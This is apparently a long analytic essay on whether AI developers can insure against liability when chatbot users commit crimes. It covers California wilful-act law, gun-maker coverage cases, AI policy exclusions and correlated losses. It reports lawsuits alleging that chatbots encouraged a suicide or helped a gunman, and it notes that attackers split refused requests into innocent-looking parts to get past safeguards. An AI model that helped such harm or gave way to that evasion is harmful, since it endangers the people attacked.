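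The most serious difference is that developers often predict the misuse in writing. They test models before release and commonly publish reports on what testers got them to do. The court in Ledesma held only that the abuse *could* be unexpected from the employer's standpoint, so a different employer, with a file of complaints about Hecht, might have lost. Marlow's testers had warned about attacks on this make of monitor, so it would be awkward for Marlow to call Reed's attack unforeseen. But a rule that denied developers insurance because they had tested carefully would give them a reason to test less.

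### What happened to gun makers

Gun companies have faced the same problem for longer, because shooting victims sue them over crimes committed by strangers. The best example for the view that this liability can be insured came in February 2022, when Remington settled for $73 million with nine families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. Fortune (2022) reported that, according to the plaintiffs, this was all the cover available from the bankrupt company's four insurers. The Insurer's *Insurers to pay Remington’s $73mn settlement with Sandy Hook families* (2022) identified them from a court filing as subsidiaries of Liberty Mutual, James River, Chubb and Swiss Re.

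The rifle legally belonged to the killer's mother, so he was not even Remington's customer. The families blamed the company's marketing of its military-style Bushmaster rifle for inspiring him (Bloomberg Law, *Sandy Hook Families Announce $73 Million Deal With Remington*, 2022). So insurers have paid a large sum for a massacre that their customer did not commit or want. But they paid as part of a settlement, which established no rule about what the policies covered. The insurers may have thought they owed the money, or preferred paying their policy limits to risking a verdict well above them.

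Courts have since been much less generous. James River, whose subsidiary had helped to pay on Remington's behalf, also insured SureFire, a maker of firearm accessories. Victims of a 2022 school shooting in Washington, DC, sued SureFire, alleging that it had aimed its marketing at impulsive young men with a propensity for violence. In March 2025 a federal court in California ruled that James River did not have to defend SureFire (Simpson Thacher, *California Court Rules That Liability Insurer Has No Duty To Defend*, 2025). SureFire had argued, in language close to that of Ledesma, that the shooting was an unexpected and independent event. The court disagreed, saying that the marketing was deliberate and that a shooting was not unforeseen given the alleged audience. It relied on earlier rulings denying drug companies cover for lawsuits over opioids.

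If SureFire means that a foreseeable crime can never be an accident, it is hard to reconcile with Ledesma. Negligence normally requires a foreseeable risk, and an employer is liable for negligent hiring only if it had some reason to think that the employee was dangerous. Under that reading of SureFire, general liability insurance would almost never cover negligent hiring, yet Ledesma held that employers can legitimately expect it to. A federal court ought to follow Ledesma where the two conflict, because the California Supreme Court has the last word on California law. SureFire can also be read more narrowly, as a case the company lost because the plaintiffs accused it of seeking out customers who were likely to shoot people, which is a different and more serious accusation than failing to screen them out.

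Policyholders' lawyers had hoped that Ledesma would settle the matter. Advocate's *We meant it when we said it* complained that lower courts often said the unintended results of deliberate conduct could seldom be accidents, and argued that the 2018 decision should end this, but it evidently hasn't. Insurance scholars and policyholders' lawyers warned that SureFire could narrow cover under many kinds of policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Wins in Opioid Cases Loom Over Gun, Climate Liability*. SureFire has appealed (Bloomberg Law's *Gun Company Appeals Ruling for Insurer in School Shooting Case*).

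Sellers of "ghost guns", guns without serial numbers that buyers assemble from kits, have done even worse. New York State and the cities of Buffalo and Rochester sued one seller for the cost of rising gun crime, alleging that it marketed kits to people who could not lawfully buy a finished gun. In *Granite State Insurance Co. v. Primary Arms, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed a ruling that the seller had no coverage. It applied Texas law, under which a deliberate act is not an accident if the injuries ordinarily follow from it or the insured could reasonably have anticipated them. The complaints included negligence claims, but the court called these "conclusory legal labels" that did not match the facts alleged (Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms No-Coverage Ruling In Ghost Gun Case* (2026)).

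A New York federal court had already reached the same result under Washington law, even though the seller said it had not intended the injuries (Simpson Thacher's *Applying Washington Law New York Court Rules That Ghost Gun Suits* (2025)). In September 2025 another seller conceded that its policy did not cover the suits (Bloomberg Law's *Liability Insurer, Firearm Seller End Ghost Gun Coverage Dispute* (2025)). On 1 September 2026 a further seller lost in the Southern District of New York in *Granite Ins. v. KM Tactical* (2026), where the plaintiffs accused it of trying to subvert state and federal gun laws.

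Simpson Thacher, a law firm that represents insurers, expects the reasoning in Primary Arms to matter in social media cases, and Meta lost its insurers' defence because of a similar view of deliberate conduct. The reasoning could also matter to AI developers, but how much depends on what the plaintiffs allege. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed at Florida State University, accuses OpenAI of building a chatbot that answered a gunman's questions. They do not appear to accuse it of advertising to gunmen, so their suit looks more like Ledesma than like the ghost-gun cases. Florida claims in its own suit that OpenAI "knowingly released" a dangerous product, which is closer to the accusations that left gun sellers without cover. The closest case would be a developer that sold a model with its safeguards removed and advertised this to people whom other chatbots had refused.

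### Who goes unpaid

Supporters of cover also argue that it helps victims get compensation. Killers are often dead, in prison or poor, so the company that failed to stop them may be the only defendant able to pay, and a small company may be able to pay only with its insurer's money. In Minkler, the California Supreme Court saw "no overriding policy reason" to deny an abuse victim money from insurance that a negligent person had bought. The law professors Erik Knutsen and Christopher French argue more broadly that refusing cover to punish a wrongdoer can hurt the victim more than the wrongdoer. French adds that insurers openly sell cover for some intentional wrongs, such as defamation.

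Insurance matters more when the defendant can't pay a judgment itself. OpenAI can pay a judgment for one death without an insurer, but a small company that built an app on somebody else's model probably can't. Insurance may still pay only a fraction of what the victim is owed. One $300,000 limit under Betty Schwartz's policy would have covered about 6% of the judgment against her.

One obvious objection is moral hazard, the risk that insured developers will take less care. The court in Ledesma answered that the threat of liability remains a significant deterrent even when insurance is available, but offered no evidence. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, goes further in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and argues that insurance can make companies more careful than they would be without it. Insurers can inspect customers, adjust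 premiums and refuse to cover companies that will not adopt safety standards. Whether the improvement outweighs the moral hazard depends on the market, and Trout thinks the government would have to intervene to get the full benefit from insuring frontier AI.

### Pleading negligence to reach the insurer

Plaintiffs who need an insurer's money have a reason to describe deliberate wrongdoing as carelessness. Ellen Pryor, an American law professor, has described how they leave out or play down the worst of what happened so that an insurer will fund the settlement. Suppose Marlow has only $3 million of its own and a $10 million policy, and the patient's family could prove losses of $8 million. If they prove negligence, they can collect all of it, $1 million from Marlow and $7 million from the insurer. If they prove that Marlow knew of the danger and the insurer successfully refuses to pay, they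 can collect at most $3 million, however large the punitive damages.

In that situation a good lawyer might say very little about the testers' report. The family would be better off, but the public might never learn that Marlow's executives had read it before the launch.

Insurers regard this as an abuse. Safeco warned in Minkler that covering Betty would encourage sham claims of negligent supervision, and collusion between plaintiffs and defendants at the insurer's expense. The court agreed that it had to be wary of such claims, but noted that an insurer can stop defending once it proves that a plaintiff has presented the insured's intentional misconduct as negligence. It added that deals like the one between Minkler and Betty are common when an insurer abandons its customer too early.

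A negligence claim therefore helps the plaintiffs only if the facts support it. In Primary Arms, the court considered the business's alleged conduct, selling to people who could not pass a background check, rather than the word "negligence". The family of the dead patient could truthfully allege that Marlow's monitoring software had missed Reed's questions, and that would be negligence whatever the complaint called it. They would find it harder to describe the launch itself as careless without mentioning what the executives knew.

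### How lawyers read the existing policies

Some lawyers think ordinary policies will cover suits over deaths linked to chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, its chief executive and others, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and explained how to do it. An article in the National Law Review, written for corporate risk managers, used the case to argue that bodily injury is an old risk even when the alleged cause is new. It suggested that general liability insurance could cover the claim over the death, and that directors-and-officers insurance could cover the claims against executives unless that policy's bodily-injury exclusion applied.

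Wiley lawyers Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025), whose firm usually acts for insurers, partly agree but are more cautious. In *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, they consider general liability cover for claims involving people who become delusional, or hurt themselves or others, after long conversations with a chatbot. They write that for most AI companies, such injuries are accidents that the company neither expected nor intended, and that the best-known chatbots have extensive safeguards. They are more doubtful about apps that other companies build on these models for children or for patients in mental-health treatment, particularly if the design prioritizes keeping users engaged. An insurer might show that the company behind such an app should have expected some users to be harmed.

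Ryan and colleagues expect arguments over whether delusions alone are "bodily injury", but fewer where somebody has died. They also warn that many general liability policies exclude injuries arising from professional services, which might include therapy given by a chatbot. The usual errors-and-omissions policy would not cover those injuries either, so the company would have to negotiate cover before anyone was hurt. They add that some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether.

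Insurance cover may be harder to establish for a suicide than for a murder. In Ledesma, the California Supreme Court considered an older case about a defective saw. The maker's insurance covered the timber that the saw cut too narrow, but not the timber that the customer deliberately cut too wide to allow for the fault. The court left that decision in place, saying that deliberate acts by the injured person raise different considerations from deliberate acts by an employee. An insurer could rely on this distinction in a suicide case, because the person who died was also the person who acted. In the two Soelberg suits, Ledesma would give OpenAI a stronger argument for cover against the claim by the murdered mother's estate than against the claim by her son's estate, although both complaints blame the same conversations.

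A developer's cover may also depend on what it told its insurer beforehand. The National Law Review article notes that insurers now ask applicants about AI and that a false answer can lead them to rescind the policy, cancelling it as though it had never existed. If Marlow's insurer asked at renewal about known safety problems and Marlow left out the testers' report, the company could lose its cover even if a court would have called Reed's attack an accident.

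## The case that the obstacle is the size of the risk, not intent

Even if the courts settled every question about intent in Marlow's favour and let it insure against attacks like Reed's, Marlow would still have to find somebody willing to sell it enough insurance. Some insurers, brokers and AI companies think this is the bigger obstacle, at least for the largest developers, because the claims could run to billions of dollars and the policies on sale for AI risks pay tens of millions.

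Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This is a guess by companies that sell AI cover, and it includes copyright claims as well as violence by chatbot users. But even a tenth of that amount would exceed the AI cover that any developer is known to have.

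### Why thousands of small claims can be worse than one large one

Insurers can pay a very large claim if enough of them share it. If a jury ordered Marlow to pay $400 million and 40 insurers had each agreed to pay a fortieth, each would lose $10 million, which a big insurer can easily afford. According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a huge loss by one customer but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that harmed many customers at once. Such a mistake would cause a correlated loss, meaning many claims that arise together from one cause.

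Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses a policy with a $1 million limit, and each business has a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer should expect to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, like fires in different cities, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 a year, so $130 million is enough to pay them.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses have built their products on Marlow's model, and the 1% is the chance that someone publishes a way around its safeguards and criminals use it against them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. An insurer with $500 million in reserve could have survived paying Marlow's $400 million judgment alone, but it could pay only 5% of the $10 billion.

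The premiums would also be very different. Suppose investors want an extra 10% a year on money they might lose. If the claims were independent, the insurer could charge each business a little over $10,000 a year, ignoring its running costs. If it had to keep $10 billion ready for the bad year, it would have to charge about $100,000, a tenth of the policy's limit. Few businesses would pay that to insure against a 1% risk.

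Businesses depend on a handful of models. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, compares the problem to terrorism or a pandemic in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on shared models the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI.

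It is less of a problem for Marlow's own insurer than for the insurers of Marlow's customers. Marlow's insurer will not have to pay damages above the policy limit, however many people sue. But if the same insurer also covers a thousand of Marlow's customers, it could have to pay on all those policies in the same month. It will consider this when deciding how much cover to sell Marlow. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that customers suffer because an outside model provider failed, on the grounds that nobody can insure them at present. If insurers did so, a company that had built hospital software on Marlow's model would have no cover when the model failed, so it would have more reason to demand the money from Marlow.

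### Why criminal misuse is hard to price

Insurers have very little evidence for estimating how often misuse of AI models will lead to claims and how much those claims will cost. American lawsuits over generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the AI insurer Testudo that CSIS cites. But most are pending or concern other matters such as copyright, so insurers can't yet use them to estimate what a claim over a death will cost.

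Suppose Marlow has had one misuse claim in four years. That is too little evidence for its insurer to estimate precisely how often such claims happen. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one claim every 160 years to one every nine months. If each claim costs $10 million, the average annual cost could be from about $60,000 to $14 million. A premium near the bottom of that range could bankrupt the insurer, and Marlow would refuse one near the top.

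Even that calculation assumes the risk stays the same from year to year, which is unlikely because criminals, unlike floods, adapt to defenses. If Marlow's chatbot refuses Reed's request, Reed can rephrase it or divide it into innocent-looking parts, then post any method that works online for others to use. The models also change quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, and that new weaknesses appear on a similar timescale. An insurer that waited for three years of claims would be pricing current models on the record of much less capable ones.

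The customer also knows more about the risk than the insurer does. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what the customer and the insurer know. CSIS considers that gap the most basic problem, since insurers often cannot see which models a business runs or whether it has safety controls.

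Crime is still insurable. Insurers sell cover against burglars and hackers, who also adapt, although the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could rely less on past claims if they tested models before insuring them, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's network. An insurer could use a figure like the success rate in the report by Marlow's testers, but would still have to guess how many people will try and how many patients will die.

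### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

The best-known figure for a developer's cover comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, which Bipasha Dey summarised for Reuters. People familiar with OpenAI's policy said it provided up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person said the amount was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The policy's terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would pay for a death that a user caused. OpenAI may well have more insurance than this, because brokers say AI companies also carry ordinary general liability and cyber policies.

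The Sandy Hook settlement came to about $8 million per family. At that rate, $300 million would be almost exactly enough for OpenAI to settle all 37 Tumbler Ridge suits. Many of those plaintiffs survived the shooting, so their claims are probably worth less, but OpenAI also faces the Soelberg and Florida State suits and a series of copyright cases. One copyright settlement with a group of authors cost its rival Anthropic $1.5 billion. According to the Financial Times, Anthropic was partly using its own money for potential settlements.

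OpenAI was considering doing the same through self-insurance, which means setting aside its own funds to pay claims. It had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned and funded by the firm it insures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI could draw on about $60 billion of investor money, and that insurers had become wary of "nuclear verdicts", exceptionally large awards of damages.

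A captive by itself does not pass the loss to anyone else. If Marlow puts $50 million into one and it pays the dead patient's family $30 million, Marlow's owners are $30 million poorer, just as they would be if Marlow had paid directly. But until the claim is paid, the money is harder to spend on something else. A captive can move some of the risk to an outsider only by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from companies that do not sell to ordinary businesses.

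The largest developers are rich enough to do this. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on the same date, according to figures in dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). However, OpenAI has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing power over the coming years, and Anthropic $900 billion, so money that looks available for claims today may already be committed.

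In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that AI "can be misused by those who wish to do harm", for example to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). According to an article in the National Law Review, Anthropic also said its existing insurance might not be enough for liability from misuse by third parties, among other causes. The company added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

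Anthropic went further on catastrophes, warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning suggests that a very rich company does not expect to be able to buy all the insurance it might need. It is only weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, since companies routinely list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over one that they left out.

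A week later Anthropic amended the prospectus, mainly to add its third-quarter results. It also added a warning that its models might soon speed up AI research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's disclosures are not available for comparison. It filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and was planning to list its shares in 2027, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026).

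### What insurers sell

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. CSIS puts the highest limits in the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Start-ups trying to enlarge that market include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and Testudo, a British company. The first has backing from Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share risks, and the second is affiliated with it. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

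A company that needs more coverage than any one insurer will sell can stack policies in a "tower", where each policy starts to pay when the one beneath it runs out. Marlow would need 20 policies of $50 million to reach $1 billion. Trout and colleagues believe that towers for AI could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on safety standards. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would profit from such a market. The report's many contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Aon, though they did not all endorse every claim.

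Existing AI policies also might not pay for Reed's attack. Munich Re has long insured against model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes, but Marlow's chatbot was accurate when it wrote working code for Reed. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, and attacks on hospitals would fall outside any purpose Marlow declared. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the insured cannot explain, which could rule out most chatbots.

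AI policies may also contain clauses on criminal, intentional or malicious acts. Outsiders generally can't check, because insurers advertise what their products cover but seldom publish the final contracts, as Leung and colleagues point out. Marlow would be covered for Reed's crime if its policy excluded only criminal acts "by the insured", but not if it excluded injury from "any criminal act". Insurers of American bars and nightclubs often use the broader wording and exclude assaults no matter who commits them, because fights between customers are the claims they most expect. An insurer that expected murders by chatbot users could do the same.

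### What the standard AI exclusions remove

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered by policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent AI cover, and they dislike it because they may have to pay for a risk they never charged for.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard American general liability forms, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes the coverage each one removes. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to the suit by the family of Reed's victim.

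| Form | What it removes if generative AI was involved | Effect on the family's suit against Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | Removes cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Leaves cover for the death in place |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under a separate form that insures a company's products and finished work | Removes cover if Marlow insures its chatbot this way |

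A restaurant that used a chatbot to write its menus could accept CG 40 47 and lose very little coverage, but the same exclusion would remove most of Marlow's reason for buying general liability insurance, because its whole business is a chatbot.

The exclusions apply to injury "arising out of" generative AI. Bloomberg Law warns that this wording can exclude losses with only an incidental connection to AI, whereas an exclusion of claims "for" a particular kind of loss is narrower. Marlow could argue that the death arose out of Reed's crime, but a loss can arise out of two things at once, and the family would allege in its complaint that the chatbot wrote the code. Marlow would probably lose that argument and, as a result, the insurer's help in paying its lawyers.

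The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an even broader exclusion, for use beyond general liability policies. It excludes claims that arise from the "use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence by any person or entity". The word "development" covers Marlow's work, and "any person" covers Reed. Policyholders' lawyers think such broad language may backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous policies against the insurer, and the meaning of a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is open to dispute.

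None of these exclusions depends on what Marlow knew or wanted. A developer that tested its chatbot thoroughly and fixed every flaw it found would lose its cover, as would one that ignored its testers. This is the strongest evidence that intent isn't the only obstacle.

### How many exclusions are in force

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to a review cited by Bloomberg Law. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that had filed for AI exclusions during the year, and reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The first number is so large because American insurers file separately in each state. Fifty insurers that each filed one exclusion in 49 states would produce 2,450 filings.

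A filing also only allows the insurer to attach the exclusion to policies, usually at renewal, and it affects only the customers whose policies include it. If Marlow's policy runs until June and its insurer files CG 40 47 in January, Marlow keeps its cover until June, and may keep it afterwards if the insurer decides not to use the form. American International Group (AIG) and Chubb, two of the largest insurers, can use the ISO exclusions. An AIG spokesman said that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law described the use of AI exclusions so far as limited, and said policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services.

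That may be changing. In November, Lucas (2026) warned brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and that most of their clients had not checked. But some insurers will probably charge higher premiums for AI risks instead of using the exclusions, as a guide for businesses in the National Law Review predicts.

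In any case, the filing numbers are a poor guide to how insurers treat AI developers. Companies with unusual risks often buy from surplus-lines insurers, which generally do not have to file their policy forms with the states. Such an insurer could exclude AI from a developer's policy without adding to the count. An insurer that would hesitate to add CG 40 47 to a restaurant's policy also has much more reason to add it to OpenAI's.

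Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, objected to the exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on an exclusion. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

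Studer mainly argued that AI will soon play some part in almost every loss, so nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes. He thought most AI risks were old risks in a new form, and was not sure that any were entirely new to insurers. The French version of the report, Saini's *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*, adds that Doyle pointed to the very small number of losses so far and wanted to understand better how they might accumulate.

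Marsh makes money by finding insurance for companies, so it wants insurers to keep selling. Its argument is persuasive for a haulage company whose dispatcher uses a chatbot, because a lorry crash is the same risk as before. It is weaker for Marlow, whose model thousands of other companies may be using at once. A small number of past losses is also weak evidence of safety when the danger is one bad year in a hundred. Studer acknowledged some of this in the letter, accepting that AI agents create "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers and insurers would have to work on together.

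### Whether more capital would solve the problem

Suppose Marlow has a $50 million policy without an AI exclusion, several patients die, and the judgments come to $400 million in compensation. If Marlow was only careless, its insurer pays $50 million and Marlow has to pay the other $350 million. With a $400 million policy, the insurer would pay the full $400 million, apart from Marlow's retention. But if a California court finds that Marlow caused the deaths wilfully, section 533 applies and the insurer pays nothing under either policy.

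More capital would therefore help only with liability that the law already allows insurers to cover. It would make no difference to Marlow's murderous founder or to punitive damages in California. It would help most after a disaster that nobody at the developer intended. But Trout and colleagues think the most extreme losses, such as those from a biological weapon or the collapse of a power grid, need special arrangements, including a mutual insurer for developers or a government backstop.

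The shortage of capital matters much less for a claim over a single death. A judgment of $10 million or $20 million is within the limits that specialist insurers already sell, and well below OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover, even if the true amount is half that. In such a case, Marlow's difficulty would be the wording of its policy and what its executives knew.

Larger policies might even lead to more disputes over intent. Suppose Marlow's insurer would have to spend $3 million on lawyers to argue that Marlow acted wilfully, with a one-in-four chance of winning. Under a $10 million policy, the argument would save it $2.5 million on average, less than the legal fees, so it would do better to pay the claim. Under a $400 million policy, the argument would save it $100 million on average. Companies will avoid an insurer known for refusing to pay, but the insurer might accept that harm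 to its reputation to save $100 million.

Legal uncertainty probably doesn't keep most insurers away. If an insurer expected the courts to excuse it from half of all misuse claims, its average cost would be half as large. That adjustment is small compared with the earlier example, where the highest plausible cost was more than 200 times the lowest. An insurer with many customers can build the legal risk into its premiums. But Marlow has only one set of judgments to pay, and the court's view of its executives' intent could decide whether the insurer contributes $400 million or nothing.

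## When knowing about a danger counts as intending the harm

Marlow's executives read the testers' report and launched the chatbot anyway, although they didn't want anyone to die. Opponents of insuring such a launch would call it deliberate, and supporters would call it careless. Whether the executives count as having intended the harm depends largely on how likely they thought it was.

Lawyers distinguish four states of mind, from the least to the most blameworthy.

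| State of mind | What the person knows or wants | Marlow's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fails to take reasonable care, often without noticing the risk | The testers miss the flaw |
| Recklessness | Knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason | The executives read the testers' report and launch anyway |
| Substantial certainty | Knows that harm is almost bound to follow, without wanting it | Reed tells Marlow which hospital he will attack tonight, staff believe him, and they leave his account open |
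| Purpose | Wants the harm | The founder tunes the chatbot to kill patients and gives it to Reed |

American injury law treats people as intending harm if they act in order to cause it or know that it is substantially certain to result, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Substantial certainty has no fixed percentage, but it means far more than a 50% chance.

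The test is awkward for large companies, since a haulage company can be almost certain that some of its lorries will crash even though it doesn't intend any crash. The Restatement's commentary therefore suggests limiting the test to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one place. Marlow could argue that it never knew which user would attack or which hospital would be attacked. But the Restatement concerns liability, and a court interpreting an insurance policy does not have to follow it.

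### Where section 533 stops

California's section 533, which bars insurance for a "wilful act", clearly applies to harm done on purpose and not to ordinary negligence. The main decision on recklessness came from a series of cases about drunk drivers. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the Supreme Court of California held that driving drunk could amount to "malice", which allows punitive damages, if the driver showed a "conscious disregard of the probable dangerous consequences". The decision left open whether a driver who acted with malice had also acted wilfully and so lost his insurance.

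The Supreme Court of California addressed this question in *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982). Donald Peterson was a passenger in a car driven by Norman Thompson, who allegedly lost control after drinking and speeding. Peterson and his wife sought punitive damages, alleging that Thompson knew serious injury was probable. Thompson objected that punitive damages would leave him without insurance for compensatory damages too.

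Justice Allen Broussard, writing for the majority, disagreed. He explained that the deterrence argument against insuring punitive damages applies whatever the defendant did, but section 533, which also removes cover for compensation, applies only if the defendant committed an intentional wrong. Conscious disregard of others' safety was not enough, so Thompson kept his cover for compensation.

This is the best authority Marlow has, but one passage conflicts with later decisions. That passage describes malice without intent as acting when the person "knows, or should know, it is highly probable that harm will result", and says that section 533 does not apply to such conduct. In *Shell Oil v. Winterthur* (1993), a dispute over the cost of cleaning up pesticide pollution in Colorado, a California appeal court agreed that a wilful act "cannot be any form of negligence" (quoted by the legal research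 service Alexi). But the court also held that an act is wilful if the insured knows that damage is highly probable or substantially certain, and other California appeal courts have used the same test.

In most cases the two decisions lead to the same result. A drunk driver usually gets home without hitting anyone, so harm on any one journey is seldom highly probable. A company that has poured waste into the ground for years may know that the damage is certain. The decisions conflict when a company knows that harm is very likely but not certain. A trial judge ought to follow Peterson because it comes from the higher court, though an insurer could argue that the remark about high probability went further than a drunk-driving case required.

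Cover also depends on whose state of mind the insurer can prove. Courts have held that section 533 does not bar cover for compensation that a company owes only because an employee acted wilfully. The law firm Horvitz & Levy acknowledges this while arguing that insurers cannot pay punitive damages. If the testers' warning reached only an engineer, Marlow could argue that it negligently failed to pass the warning on. It could not argue this if its executives had read the report.

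A verdict in an earlier case may not settle whether the insured acted wilfully. In *Clemmer v. Hartford Insurance Co.* (1978), a jury had convicted Dr. Lovelace of second-degree murder for killing another doctor. The victim's family won about $2 million from Lovelace and tried to collect it from his insurer. The Supreme Court of California recounts that the trial court let the family argue that the killing was not wilful, despite the conviction. Marlow's executives might likewise have to explain what they knew twice, once in a trial about the patient's death and again in a trial about the insurance.

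### Harm the insured expected

General liability policies also contain their own test. The insurer in the J. C. Penney case relied on both section 533 and an exclusion for damages "either expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", according to the Supreme Court of California. Unlike the statute, the exclusion is part of the contract, so Marlow could try to negotiate a narrower one. The exclusion also matters in the many states without a statute like section 533.

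The word "expected" puts Marlow's cover at risk, because a company can expect harm that it does not want. Under *Shell Oil*, an insurer in California must show that the insured actually knew or believed that this kind of damage was substantially certain or highly likely. Some other courts ask what the insured should have expected. In *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979), an Iowa city's pumping station failed repeatedly and flooded a family's basement with sewage. A federal appeal court held that the city's insurer had to pay for the first flood but not the later ones, because by then the city knew the cause and should have realised there was a substantial probability of another. Under that approach, Marlow might keep its cover for Reed's attack but lose it for a second attack by the same method if it had left the flaw open in between.

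### "Deliberate acts" in British policies

British policies sometimes exclude "deliberate acts" instead. The leading case on that wording is the UK Supreme Court's *Burnett or Grant v International Insurance Company of Hanover Ltd* (2021). In 2013 Craig Grant died outside an Aberdeen bar after a doorman, Jonas Marcius, put him in a neck hold. A jury convicted Marcius only of assault, and the judge thought his actions "badly executed, not badly motivated". Marcius's employer, a security firm, had gone into liquidation, and Grant's widow claimed against its liability insurer. The policy excluded liability "arising out of deliberate acts" of an employee.

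The insurer argued that this included acts that were reckless about causing injury. The widow argued that it meant acts intended to cause the specific injury that resulted, which here was death or at least serious harm. The court held instead that the exclusion applies if the employee meant to cause any injury, even a slight one, but not if he was only reckless. Lord Hamblen reasoned that an insurer that wanted "deliberate" to include recklessness would say so clearly, and that excluding reckless acts would remove much of the cover a security firm needs, since doormen are likely to use force. Marlow could similarly argue that misuse by its users is one of the main reasons an AI developer buys liability insurance.

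A British policyholder may still lose its cover for recklessness under a different clause. Many policies require the insured to take reasonable precautions, and Lacey writes in *‘Deliberate acts’ exclusion disapplied* that recklessness is enough to breach that condition. She cites *Fraser v Furman* (1967), in which the Court of Appeal said that the insured must have recognised the danger and not cared whether anyone averted it. A developer who was only careless would not breach the condition, but an executive who read the testers' report and replied that repairs could wait until next year might.

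### Losses the insured already knew about

An insurer may also refuse to pay for a loss that the insured knew about when it bought the policy, even if the insured never intended the loss. But in *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral* (1995), the California Supreme Court applied this known-loss rule narrowly. Before the insurer's policies began, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had told Montrose, which made the pesticide DDT, that it might be responsible for pollution at a waste site. The court held that the pollution was still insurable because nobody had yet established that Montrose was liable for it.

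American insurers responded by adding a clause to the standard general liability form. It removes cover if the insured, or an employee responsible for handling claims, knew before the policy began that the injury had already happened, at least in part. The clause is stricter than Montrose, but it still concerns knowledge of injuries, not of dangers. No patient had died when Marlow's testers wrote their report, so the clause would not apply to Reed's attack. It would apply if Marlow had renewed its policy knowing that hackers had already injured patients through the same flaw, and those patients then got worse.

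### What the developer told its insurer

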